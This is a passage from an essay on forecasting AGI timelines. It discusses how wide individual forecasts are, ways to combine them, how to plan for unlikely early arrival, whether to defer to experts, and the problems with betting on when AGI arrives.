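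Ord added that many of these people have broad timelines themselves. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thought a policymaker who understood this forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive, and that this conclusion would be closer to the truth than "four years".

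Ord's median forecast was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. His milestone was AI that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and was powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

Combining forecasts quickly widens the range of likely dates. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median forecasts of 4, 13 and 40 years for automating remote jobs. If each had assigned a constant chance per year, an equal mixture of the three forecasts would have a median of between 11 and 12 years and an 80% interval from about 1 to 73 years.

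Ord's advice is good protection against treating a median as a date, but it doesn't settle how much probability belongs in the next five years. Benson-Tilsen's timeline, with a median around 2075, is at least as broad as Ord's. Under any scoring rule, someone who spreads probability over a century will score badly if the evidence points to the next three years. Disagreement is a reason to widen a forecast only to the extent that the other people have evidence or skill that the forecaster lacks.

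### Planning for something improbable

Ord also drew lessons for planning. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gave transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by then. A book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thought people working on AI risk probably undervalued slow projects such as founding a research field, although he wanted governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival.

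One reader agreed that forecasts should span a wide range of dates but still thought most people should work on short-timeline scenarios. This reader gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but mostly argued about where work does the most good. The reader's reasons were that fewer people have prepared for AGI arriving early, the danger is greater if it does, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. The reader also thought that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AGI comes later, more so than work aimed at long timelines does if AGI comes early.

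A small calculation keeps the two questions apart. If *p* is the chance of short timelines, and each kind of work is useful only in the case it prepares for, then work on short timelines is better when it does more than

(1 − p) / p

times as much good in its own case as the other work does in the long one. At 20% the threshold is 4, at 50% it is 1, and at 1% it is 99. Someone can therefore think that AGI is unlikely within five years and still sensibly spend every working day preparing for it. For the same reason, what people work on is poor evidence of what they believe.

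Short timelines don't always make work more valuable. Another reader pointed out that research on giving AI the right goals is less likely to succeed if time is short, and preferred efforts to delay AGI. Mowshowitz thought a good plan must allow for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and include a fallback in case it comes later.

### Deferring to experts

People who can't judge the arguments themselves may do well to adopt the experts' forecast, but first they must decide who the experts are. Grace and colleagues warn that knowing about AI doesn't necessarily make researchers good at forecasting it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and it didn't. The 2024 survey had a response rate of 10%, and it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. Employees of those companies can see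 unreleased systems, but they also have money and reputations at stake, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to take such jobs.

Experts may also have copied one another's forecasts. If ten people give 50% because they all trust the same colleague, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that colleague's opinion. The reader who gave 50% within five years tried to avoid this by giving probabilities close to those they would have given without deferring to anyone.

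Someone who trusts two forecasters equally still has to choose how to combine their forecasts. The ordinary average of Demski's 30% and Benson-Tilsen's 1% is 15.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 6%. Adding a third forecaster at 0.1% lowers the ordinary average to about 10% and the geometric one to 1.6%, so one extreme forecast can have a large or fairly small effect depending on the method.

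Bouchard refused to raise the 1-in-1,000 figure toward other people's estimates, seeing this as following the herd. Bouchard also noted that the figure looks less unusual beside the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters, whose medians are after 2045. But a forecaster with a late median can still give a substantial chance of an early arrival. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027. Even those asked about occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037. These forecasts are evidence against both Amodei's near-certainty and Bouchard's 1 in 1,000.

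### Offers to bet

People lose money on a bet if they're wrong, so it's suspicious when someone states an extreme probability but won't bet on it. A commenter on a post about Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

Suppose a person with short timelines stakes $1,000 against a sceptic's $9,000 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. If that person puts the chance at 30%, they expect to gain $2,000 on average, and if the sceptic puts it at 1%, the sceptic expects to gain $900. Both should want the bet if they care only about the average result.

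But money may be worth little after AGI arrives, because everyone is either dead or rich. If the winnings were only a tenth as useful, the person with 30% credence would expect to lose the equivalent of $430, and we couldn't infer anything about their credence from their refusal to bet. The commenter accepted that the offer wouldn't work for people certain that doom or utopia would soon follow AGI, but called that view extreme.

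The sceptic can get around this by paying the other person $1,000 now, in return for a larger sum at the end of 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. If we ignore interest, both should accept any repayment between about $1,010 and $1,430. However, this is very close to a loan. If a bank charges 6% a year, the borrower can get $1,000 for four years and repay $1,262, so the sceptic has to offer better terms. Anyone might accept those terms just because they are cheaper than a bank loan. The commenter suggested taking out bank loans until another one is no longer worthwhile and then accepting the bet as well, but few people would do this in practice.

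Very low probabilities are even harder to test. Someone who gives AGI by 2032 a chance of 1 in 1,000 should, in theory, be willing to risk $1,000 to win $10. But the $1,000 would earn far more than $10 in a savings account over six years, so refusing the bet would be sensible. The two sides would also need to agree in advance on what counts as AGI, which Demski and Benson-Tilsen never managed to do. Bets on nearer events, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue next year, avoid most of these problems, but people with very different AGI timelines may agree about those events and have nothing to bet on.
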